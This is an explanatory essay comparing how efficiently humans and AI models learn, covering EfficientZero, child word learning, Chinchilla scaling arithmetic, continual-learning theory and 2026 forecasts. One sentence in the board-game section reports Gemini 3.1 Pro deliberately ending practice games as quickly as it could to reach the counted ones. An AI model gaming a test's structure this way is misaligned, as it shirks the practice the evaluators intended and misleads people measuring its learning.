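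People may do something similar, since the hippocampus replays memories and the brain may work on problems outside awareness. Byrnes doubts that much of this happens unconsciously. He also argues that someone replaying a memory pays little attention to the world, so replay takes the place of new experience instead of adding to it. But this argument doesn't apply to sleep, when people take in little anyway. The total of 99,000 hours counts only waking time, so it leaves out any practice in sleep, just as EfficientZero's two hours leave out its imagined games.

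Which count is right depends on its purpose. An engineer with one fragile robot needs to know how many hours the robot must spend moving. Someone who wants to know whether brains use a better learning algorithm also needs to know how much computing each learner does per hour of experience, and nobody can yet measure that for a brain. Both are easy to report for a machine. On robot tasks, EfficientZero V2 simulates 32 situations before each action, or 3.2 million over 100,000 actions, not including those it uses to update old recordings.

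### Words and tokens

Language models have no equivalent of EfficientZero's two hours of play. Patel estimates that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a millionfold, though his figures imply a range from about 50,000-fold upwards.

Other estimates of human experience are of the same order. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives 30 to 40 million words as a rough upper limit by the age of three. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses 100 million by the age of 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million, and *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses 350 million for a college student. So uncertainty about the human total can't explain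 a gap of many thousandfold.

The gap is also large for small models. *Reading Without a Reader* followed a model with 160 million weights through training on about 300 billion tokens, or 2,300 times the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered. At the end of training, the model scored 74% on a grammar test where guessing would give about 50%.

But a leading model learns much more from its text than a child does, and a model that matched only a 13-year-old's English would need far less text than today's leading models use. If we could divide a leading model's training text among its skills, the amount per skill might look much more reasonable, but nobody has a list of skills that would allow this.

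A better approach is to train a model on about as many words as a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of six and 36 months. Children tended to learn words more readily if the models gave those words higher probabilities. Frank compared how quickly children and models learn as their experience grows. He used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say at different ages, and trained models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard.

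In Frank's statistical model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

t^κ

where t is the child's age and κ measures acceleration. If every hour of listening were worth the same, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. Frank's estimates for five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Even with κ at 10, doubling the age would multiply the odds by about 1,000. For the language models, κ was about 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child may pick up "ibex" after a few mentions at the zoo.

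If early experience helps a child learn more from later experience, the average number of exposures per word is a poor guide to how well an older child learns the next one. However, a child's brain also matures over these years, and Frank's figures don't separate the effects of age and experience. Parents' reports also measure what children say, which depends partly on their control of speech. His result is good evidence that children get faster at learning words and that standard language models of this size don't, but it is weaker evidence about the cause.

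### The senses and the genome

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to, while a model trained only on text must learn their meanings from other words. How much data this sensory experience adds depends on the unit used to measure it. Patel estimates that a person's sensory experience up to adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a leading model's training data.

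If we count nerve signals instead, the result reverses, and the child has received more data than the model. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying roughly ten bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the eyes, that makes about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 million billion bits over the 200 million waking seconds before a child turns 12. A collection of 40 trillion text tokens, at about four bits each, contains a fifteenth as much.

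The two estimates differ more than a thousandfold because most of what the eye sends is repetitive. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits but learns almost nothing new. Patel and Byrnes both point out that people born blind lack most of this data yet are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and still develop full general intelligence.

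The case of blind people is strong evidence that the number of bits matters little. But a blind child can still touch objects, move among them and find out what happens when she drops one, so the case doesn't show that experience other than language is unimportant. The argument about deaf people is weaker, because a child whose parents sign may receive plenty of language, and deaf children who have no accessible language in their early years often have lasting difficulties. People also choose much of their experience. A child who doesn't understand something can ask about it, whereas a model in pretraining is trained on whatever text comes next.

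Some people add evolution to the human total, arguing that it trained the brain for hundreds of millions of years before birth. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to contain a trained network. It has about 3 billion letters, which he counts as three gigabytes, whereas a leading model takes up terabytes. There are only four possible letters, so each carries at most two bits and the whole genome holds at most about 0.75 gigabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses (connections between its cells). That leaves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each, so the genome can't specify them one by one.

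That rules out inheriting the kind of knowledge a language model stores, but people could still inherit other advantages. A short description can specify a network's layout, its rewards and how its connections change, as a few pages of code do for AlphaZero. The image network in Dubey and colleagues' experiment had a useful assumption about similarity built in before it was trained on any pictures, and that took hardly any code. Patel thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for learning, but he objects that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model needs so much purpose-made data for each further skill.

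### How much data a larger network could save

Another explanation for people's efficiency is the size of their brains. Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain may have 20 times as many connections as a leading model has weights, if Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion weights is right. Patel answers with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

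L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss in predicting text, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers find A, B, E, a and b by fitting the formula to many training runs.

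The computing cost of training is roughly proportional to N × D. At a fixed cost, raising N by 1% means lowering D by 1%. The larger network reduces the second term by about a% of its value, and the smaller amount of data raises the third by about b% of its value. At the best division of the budget, known as compute-optimal, these effects cancel out:

a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ

The second term is therefore b/a times the third, and together they equal (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ. Now let the network grow without limit. The second term disappears, and a smaller amount of data, D′, gives the same loss as before if

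B/D′ᵇ = (1 + b/a) × B/Dᵇ

which means that

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the original values, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, an infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less data. Patel rounds this to ten. A network 20 times larger, which by his figures is the size of the brain, would need only about 4.5 times less.

Corrected values don't strengthen the case for size. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a saving of 7.1 times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) set the two exponents equal and got 0.3527, which also gives 7.1. If people are thousands of times more efficient, as Patel believes, size alone can't be the reason according to this formula.

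However, the result depends on the starting point. Developers often train a model on far more text than the compute-optimal amount, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. If a model has trained on ten times that amount, its size accounts for more of its remaining loss. With the original values, unlimited size would then reduce the data needed by a factor of about 29, still far short of a thousand.

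A more serious problem is that researchers fitted the formula to networks very unlike brains. These had up to 16 billion weights, and most were trained on several tokens or more per weight. A person with 100 trillion synapses who has encountered 200 million words has about two-millionths of a word per synapse. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the five runs with the least data per weight, all below 0.4 tokens, had higher losses than the formula predicted. The formula may therefore overestimate how well very large networks perform with ordinary training.

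Later formulas try to correct this. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found the largest errors where model size and data were most out of balance. It raises the sum of the second and third terms to a power, so that the benefit of a larger network depends on how much data it has. The derivation above still works because the power applies equally to both sides, but the exponents must be refitted and the saving may change. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found that the benefit of extra data grew with model size, whereas the Chinchilla formula predicts no change.

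The original formula also doesn't distinguish new text from repeated text. Bryant (2026) points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that it therefore can't represent overfitting, in which a large network memorises its examples and gets worse at predicting new ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) report in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that repeating text beyond a certain point does more harm than good, though a stronger penalty on large weights reduces the harm.

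Better training can also change the constants. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated text, stronger penalties, larger networks and groups of networks that pool their predictions. At 200 million tokens, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard, this method was projected to match ordinary training with 5.17 times less data. That figure already includes the benefit of larger networks, so multiplying it by 8.5 would be wrong.

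Finally, the formula predicts average loss on text, not how much practice a trained network needs to learn one more skill. It gives good reason to doubt that ordinary language models will become as efficient as people through size alone, but it can't show whether people's advantage comes from a better algorithm, richer experience or the ability to choose what to learn from.

### Byrnes's driving test

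Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with a company's entire training data, so he proposes a comparison in which the machine also gets general experience before learning to drive. An engineer would let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, then give it 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. Byrnes says no existing algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would already have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

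The writer he was answering agreed that some ideas were still missing, particularly about how a system could build and keep improving a model of the world. But he gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. He doubted that this would be easier than the companies' methods, because the network might need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current computer.

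This reply weakens Byrnes's argument from what companies have done, because a company might reject a method that worked if the network couldn't fit in a car. But it doesn't meet his test, which is whether general experience can make 30 hours of lessons enough. Two years of driving for eight hours a day would be about 5,800 hours, nearly 200 times as long as the lessons. Byrnes's prediction will remain untested until somebody gives a system the varied experience and then the lessons.

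### What a fair experiment would hold fixed

The driving test fixes the amount of earlier experience and the amount of practice. A fair experiment would also need to set a target score and record how much practice each learner needed to reach it. To test the learning of many skills, researchers could invent ten games, new to both the people and the machine, and have each learner practise all ten over the same weeks. The machine would have to use a single set of weights for all ten games, and the people and the machine would get the same instructions and the same cues about which game they were playing.

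Giving people and machines the same prior experience is harder, because researchers can't give a machine a human childhood or erase what an adult has learned. They could get closer by recording what the machine had trained on and by testing people and machines on several versions of each game, some with familiar pictures and some without, as Dubey and colleagues did. If people lost most of their lead when the pictures became unfamiliar, that lead would have come largely from prior knowledge. If they kept it, a difference in learning ability would become a more likely explanation.

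The experimenters would have to report the machine's real play, imagined play and computation separately. They would also have to count the trial runs engineers used to choose its settings, because a program that learns a game in two hours may owe those settings to many earlier attempts at the same game. They would have to keep people who gave up in the results and cap the score for each game at 100%. A second test a month later would show whether the people or the machine had forgotten the first games while learning the last ones.

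## Whether the gap is a lasting limit of deep learning

Nobody has run such an experiment, so among people who agree that machines still learn less efficiently than humans, some conclude that deep learning has a permanent weakness and others that it will catch up within years. They also use the word "limit" to mean three different things: a limit of any neural network that learns by gradient descent, a limit of how developers train models today, or the fact that nobody has yet paid for an experiment.

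Only a mathematical proof, or a long series of failures by well-funded groups using varied methods, could show that no network of this kind will ever learn as people do. A limit of current practice could disappear as soon as developers changed their methods, for example by no longer freezing a model's weights at release. A network might well fail Byrnes's driving test, but nobody has funded the experiment and no network has yet been tested.

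### The argument for a lasting limit

The argument that deep learning can't lead to human-like learning has three premises: people learn many skills over the same period, from modest experience, and keep most of them; no existing algorithm does this; and larger versions of existing systems won't do it either.

In 2025, Yarrow Bouchard, who puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000, used AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, to support the claim about people. By Bouchard's count, AlphaStar imitated 971,000 human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had only 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. Another estimate of its self-play, based on the program's published training speed, is 13,300 years,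 which lowers the ratio to about 570.

The best objection is that the professional had already learned a great deal before opening the game. Dubey and colleagues' game experiments showed how much such knowledge helps. People also forget old skills. These points weaken the claim about human learning but don't refute it, because familiar visual cues probably explained only part of people's lead over the learning program, and people had to learn much of their earlier knowledge too.

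The claim about existing algorithms is true only of the whole combination of abilities. EfficientZero learns single games quickly, MACR adds skills with little forgetting, and a language model has more skills than anyone has listed. Language models can also work out unfamiliar games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The software developer Simon Willison notes that it did so with OpenAI's own harness (the program that connects a model to the test), which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the standard harness, the same model scored 62.7% and cost $26,000 instead of $19,000, so much of what looked like a limit on its learning came from the software around it.

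Bouchard cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that scaling up language models' reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year. The Chinchilla formula also suggests that larger networks alone can't reduce the need for data enough. But developers improve their methods as well as their models' size. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which gives agents long tasks in unfamiliar environments, found that their speed of learning doubled roughly every three months from one generation of models to the next, which would be a 16-fold gain in a year. This doesn't show how much scale contributed, since newer models differ from older ones in many ways, but it casts doubt on any forecast that holds the methods fixed.

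Even if all three claims were true, the conclusion would cover only the algorithms that exist now. It would be a lasting limit only if nobody ever found a better way to train a neural network, and Bouchard allows that new ideas within deep learning could one day change that conclusion.

### A proof about perfect continual learning

One theoretical result might seem to supply the missing assumption. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, asked what an algorithm would need in order never to forget a task. Suppose each task has a pass mark, such as an average loss below some threshold, and let Sₜ be the set of all weight settings that pass task t. An optimal algorithm must have weights, after each task, that satisfy

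θₜ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₜ

which means that the current weights θₜ pass every task so far. It has to manage this for any sequence of tasks from a given collection. It sees one task at a time, but it may carry any extra information forward, such as EWC's estimates of each weight's importance.

A simplified network whose weights are on-off switches shows why this is hard. Suppose each task names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a particular position, for example switch 1 on, switch 4 off or switch 7 on. Each task is easy by itself, because seven of the eight combinations of its three switches satisfy it. But 100 switches have about 10³⁰ combinations, and after a few hundred tasks, hardly any or none of these may satisfy every task. Finding a combination that does is a problem called 3-SAT. It is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer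 can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe there is none. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard under mild conditions.

They also prove that it generally requires what they call perfect memory. Suppose a network has a single weight, which must lie between 2 and 6 for chess and between 5 and 9 for Go. After learning chess, the weight is 3. If the algorithm has kept only that number, it can't determine that 5.5 would preserve chess and 8 would ruin it. It has to store the range that works for chess. Perfect memory means keeping whatever about the past could affect a later choice, which doesn't have to include every past example. Here, the two ends of the range are enough.

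Both results would also apply to brains, because the definition covers any procedure that updates its state from one task to the next, whether it uses gradient descent or nerve cells. A brain that never forgot anything, whatever tasks it met, would also have to solve an NP-hard problem. The proof rules out perfect memory, which the force-field experiments showed brains don't have either, so it can't explain why people forget less than networks do.

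The difficulty also comes from allowing the tasks to be almost anything. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that older methods of learning in sequence are reliable because they assume that successive observations are related. A person's skills usually are related, since they share a body and a physical world. NP-hardness also describes only the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that even fitting a network of three units perfectly to its examples is NP-complete, yet engineers have since trained far larger networks successfully. The switch problem is just as hard when all the tasks are visible from the start, so the hardness is not specific to learning in sequence.

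The part about memory is more useful to engineers. Knoblauch and colleagues say it explains why replaying old examples generally works better than methods such as EWC, which penalise changes to the weights. In the experiment that added ten tasks to an agent, EWC preserved more of what the agent had learned than replay did, but the store of recordings was small, so the agent's memory was far from perfect.

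### How earlier claims fared

There is no proof that the gap is a lasting limit, but the history of similar claims offers some guidance. Hadsell in 2016 and MIT Technology Review in 2020 each made several claims, and some have held up better than others.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No network can handle images, games and sound (2016) | False. Gato already combined images and control in 2022, and many models now take in text, pictures and sound |
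| One network can't learn several Atari games together (2016) | False. ScaleZero learned 26 in one run and Newt 27 |
| A network that learns games in turn forgets the earlier ones (2016) | Still true of ordinary training, but several methods greatly reduce the loss |
| A program as good as Agent57 must learn its 57 games separately (2020) | Weakened. Joint training has matched separate training on 26 games, but at lower scores than Agent57's |
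| AI is far from an infant's versatility (2020) | False if versatility means the number of skills, but still largely true if it means learning new ones from little experience |

Researchers often worked around these obstacles. Hadsell wanted a network that could learn many games by playing them, but Gato learned by imitating expert players, and language models learned by imitating human writing. When joint training of agents started to work, the main changes were larger networks, better-scaled losses and layers in which different tasks could use different parts. None of these changes resembled the brain's division between hippocampus and cortex. Developers might work around the remaining gap in the same way, by making models useful for new work without making them learn as people do.

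The failure of the earlier claims is only weak evidence that the remaining one will fail, because researchers solved the easier problems first. Even so, recent sceptics have soon turned out to be wrong. Bouchard wrote in late 2025 that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. OpenAI says that within a year Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Bouchard also wrote that AI couldn't learn from video in anything like the way language models learn from text. But earlier in 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues had already presented Dreamer 4, which learned a working model of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It learned most of what a player's actions do even when only 100 of those hours included the keyboard and mouse commands.

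Optimists have had to revise their views too. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel says that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work, but it couldn't. He thinks it is reasonable to set a new test when a system passes the old one and still can't do the job the test was meant to represent.

### A forecast for 2026

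Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, a deadline that is now close. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed.

Evidence from the first half of the year counted against his view. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes a test that used Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. It was published on 1 July by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The models got the rulebook, a list of the cards and a map, and played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. They could take notes, and Epoch told them that only the last fifth of their games would count. Their scores did not improve. An experienced human player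 scored 20 out of 21, far above any of the models.

The models made poor use of their practice. Before each game, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst. Decks fall roughly into 32 kinds, but each model used a single kind in at least half of its practice games, and some used one kind in all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro deliberately ended four practice games as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted. During play, cards also serve as health and time, because each injury removes some from the deck and the day ends when none are left. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost about 2.1 cards a round to injuries, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a player who moves at random. The two models had about eight rounds a day to pursue their goals, compared with the expert's 15.

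Written advice from an experienced player raised the models' scores by only 2 to 3.5 points, which suggested that better notes alone wouldn't have been enough, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on, but thought special training could probably improve their play.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts after finding one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Finding it was an achievement, but it showed little about gradual improvement with practice. Stronger evidence came from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans on EBR-bench*. Two versions of Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people did.

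In about five months, the models went from no visible learning on this test to improving nearly as much as people do. Whether that fulfils Douglas's prediction depends on what counts as satisfying. Ten games of one board game are a small sample of what people learn over months, and a model that improves through its notes may lose the skill when the notes are gone. Research on lasting changes continues. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, for example, proposes a new way for language models to retain knowledge. By early December the prediction had not come true in any strong sense, but it looked much better than it had in July. Patel's forecast of December 2025 has held up better so far. He expected gradual progress, with the first products that developers call continual learning arriving in 2026 and human-level continual learning taking another five to ten years.

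### What might close the gap

Byrnes expects that human-level AI will need an undiscovered algorithm that is closer to the brain's. He guesses that something like a single consumer graphics card could run it at human speed, and could even train it from scratch. He bases this guess mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and only partly on how little experience people need. He also says that brains differ from language models in that they never stop learning, plan with learned models of the world, and don't learn by imitation in the way that language models do.

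But the difference in design may not cause the difference in efficiency. EfficientZero, an ordinary deep network, also plans with a learned model of the world. Byrnes himself grants that there is a consistent explanation in which the brain is efficient because it resembles a language model with 100 trillion weights, though he believes this explanation is wrong.

Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current algorithms lack something fundamental, but they draw opposite conclusions about the danger. Bouchard thinks AGI is probably far away because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes worries that someone could find it and then need very little hardware for AGI. The gap doesn't settle their disagreement, because a missing idea could take a short or a long time to find.

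The writer who gave a scaled-up EfficientZero V2 a 60% chance of learning to drive disagrees with both of them and thinks known methods would close most of the gap: world models, replay, synthetic data, larger networks and better continual learning. Some early results are encouraging. In a 2026 experiment, researchers trained a language model on 160 million tokens of grid patterns that evolved by hidden rules. It then learned from ordinary text, mathematics or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained from scratch. In a 2025 experiment, a model wrote new documents related to those it already had. Training on these gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times as much original text would have given.

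These savings are useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gap that Patel describes, and nobody has shown that they multiply when combined. The writer also concedes that nobody has built a world model broad enough for the range of work that language models do. Most of the ingredients reduce the experience needed by using more computing, so the writer expects training an AGI to need at least 1,000 times the computing that the best consumer card can provide. This is the writer's main disagreement with Byrnes, who thinks a better algorithm could reduce the need for both experience and computing.

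Sutton, who helped create reinforcement learning, blames current practice for the gap. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at a new company, Oak Lab, argued that the world is far too complex for any model to learn in advance, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. They gave the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first these people can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet.

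Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His cure combines continual backpropagation, which keeps adding fresh units, with a separate step size for every weight:

θᵢ ← θᵢ − αᵢ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i and αᵢ is its own step size, which the network also learns. Suppose a weight that matters for chess has a step size of 0.0001 and a spare weight has one of 0.1. If a lesson in Go gives both a gradient of 1, the spare weight moves 1,000 times as far, and the chess weight hardly changes. EWC also protects some weights more than others, but it calculates their importance with a fixed formula after each task. Javed said that developers couldn't simply apply the new method to an existing model and would have to train one from the beginning, so that it learned how to learn while learning everything else.

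This is a proposal for better deep learning, so if Sutton is right, the gap isn't a limit of neural networks. But he and Javed haven't yet shown that the proposal works, though they hope to over the next couple of years. Continual backpropagation by itself doesn't protect old skills. EfficientZero and Newt both learn a model of the world and plan with it, so Sutton went too far when he said that nobody had managed this. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstract ideas it has discovered for itself, is easier to defend.

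Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the search for a special algorithm is a distraction. Transformer quotes his view that developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it". His claim is about behaviour, so a model with frozen weights and excellent notes could prove him right. The board-game results are the best evidence for his view so far, although they don't show whether the improvement came from scale or from training aimed at this kind of task. Byrnes's argument about long chains of new concepts is the main reason to doubt that scaling will be enough, and ten games are too few to test that argument.

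### How much the gap matters

A model that learns inefficiently can still be very capable, because its developer pays for the learning once and then uses the result many times. Suppose it costs C to teach a model some task, each use then costs c, and a person would charge w to do the same work. Over n uses, the model is cheaper if C + n × c is less than n × w, or

n > C / (w − c)

If C is $1 million, w is $5 and c is $1, the model pays for itself after 250,000 uses. A task that millions of people need, such as repairing a spreadsheet, will soon pass that number. For a task that comes up 500 times in one laboratory, the model would pay for itself only if better learning brought C below $2,000.

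Models can evidently solve hard mathematics problems and write software without learning the way people do. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and models write much of AI companies' own code. They do this with frozen weights, after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

Many copies of a model can also gather experience at the same time. In a reply to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a reader imagined an AI system that needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person but has tens of thousands of copies at work. With 10,000 copies, the system would collect that experience in a tenth of the time a person takes. The reader added that this wouldn't work for a skill such as winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies to 1,000 different wars.

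The gap matters most where experience is private, rare or constantly changing. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel answers that every laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task will be different again, so nobody would build a training programme for each. Bouchard cites psychotherapy, where there are hardly any recordings to learn from because sessions are private. Some companies do update a model's weights after release. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the programming tool Cursor does this with data from many users at once, but this does not help someone who wants to teach the model something only they need.

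Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, answers no, based on early evidence. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that six models tested on 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles, could not yet take over the staff's jobs.

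Todd (December 2026) replied in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. On another test, models judge philosophical arguments and researchers compare their scores with experts' scores. If the trend since 2023 continues, the models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that a few abilities, such as creative writing and choosing good research problems, may be improving more slowly than the rest. His evidence makes a permanent barrier unlikely, but trends don't always continue, and lawyers are still needed for the roughly 84% of legal tasks that GPT-6.2 failed.

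The divide between checkable and open-ended work also doesn't quite match the difference between how people and machines learn. A model has read millions of short stories, which are open-ended work, but it may never have seen anything like the calculations in one company's peculiar accounting software, which are easy to check. Better performance on open-ended tasks could therefore come from more training data, without any improvement in how the model learns.

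The same ambiguity affects explanations of why businesses have been slow to use AI. Kapoor and colleagues think the pace depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Patel blames the models' inability to learn a job as well as a new employee does. Companies hire strangers all the time and expect them to learn the job, and he thinks they would take on AI workers even faster if these could learn as well. If Patel is right, a model that learned on the job would spread quickly through workplaces that have so far made little use of AI, whereas on Kapoor and colleagues' view it would still have to wait for managers, regulators and customers to adapt.
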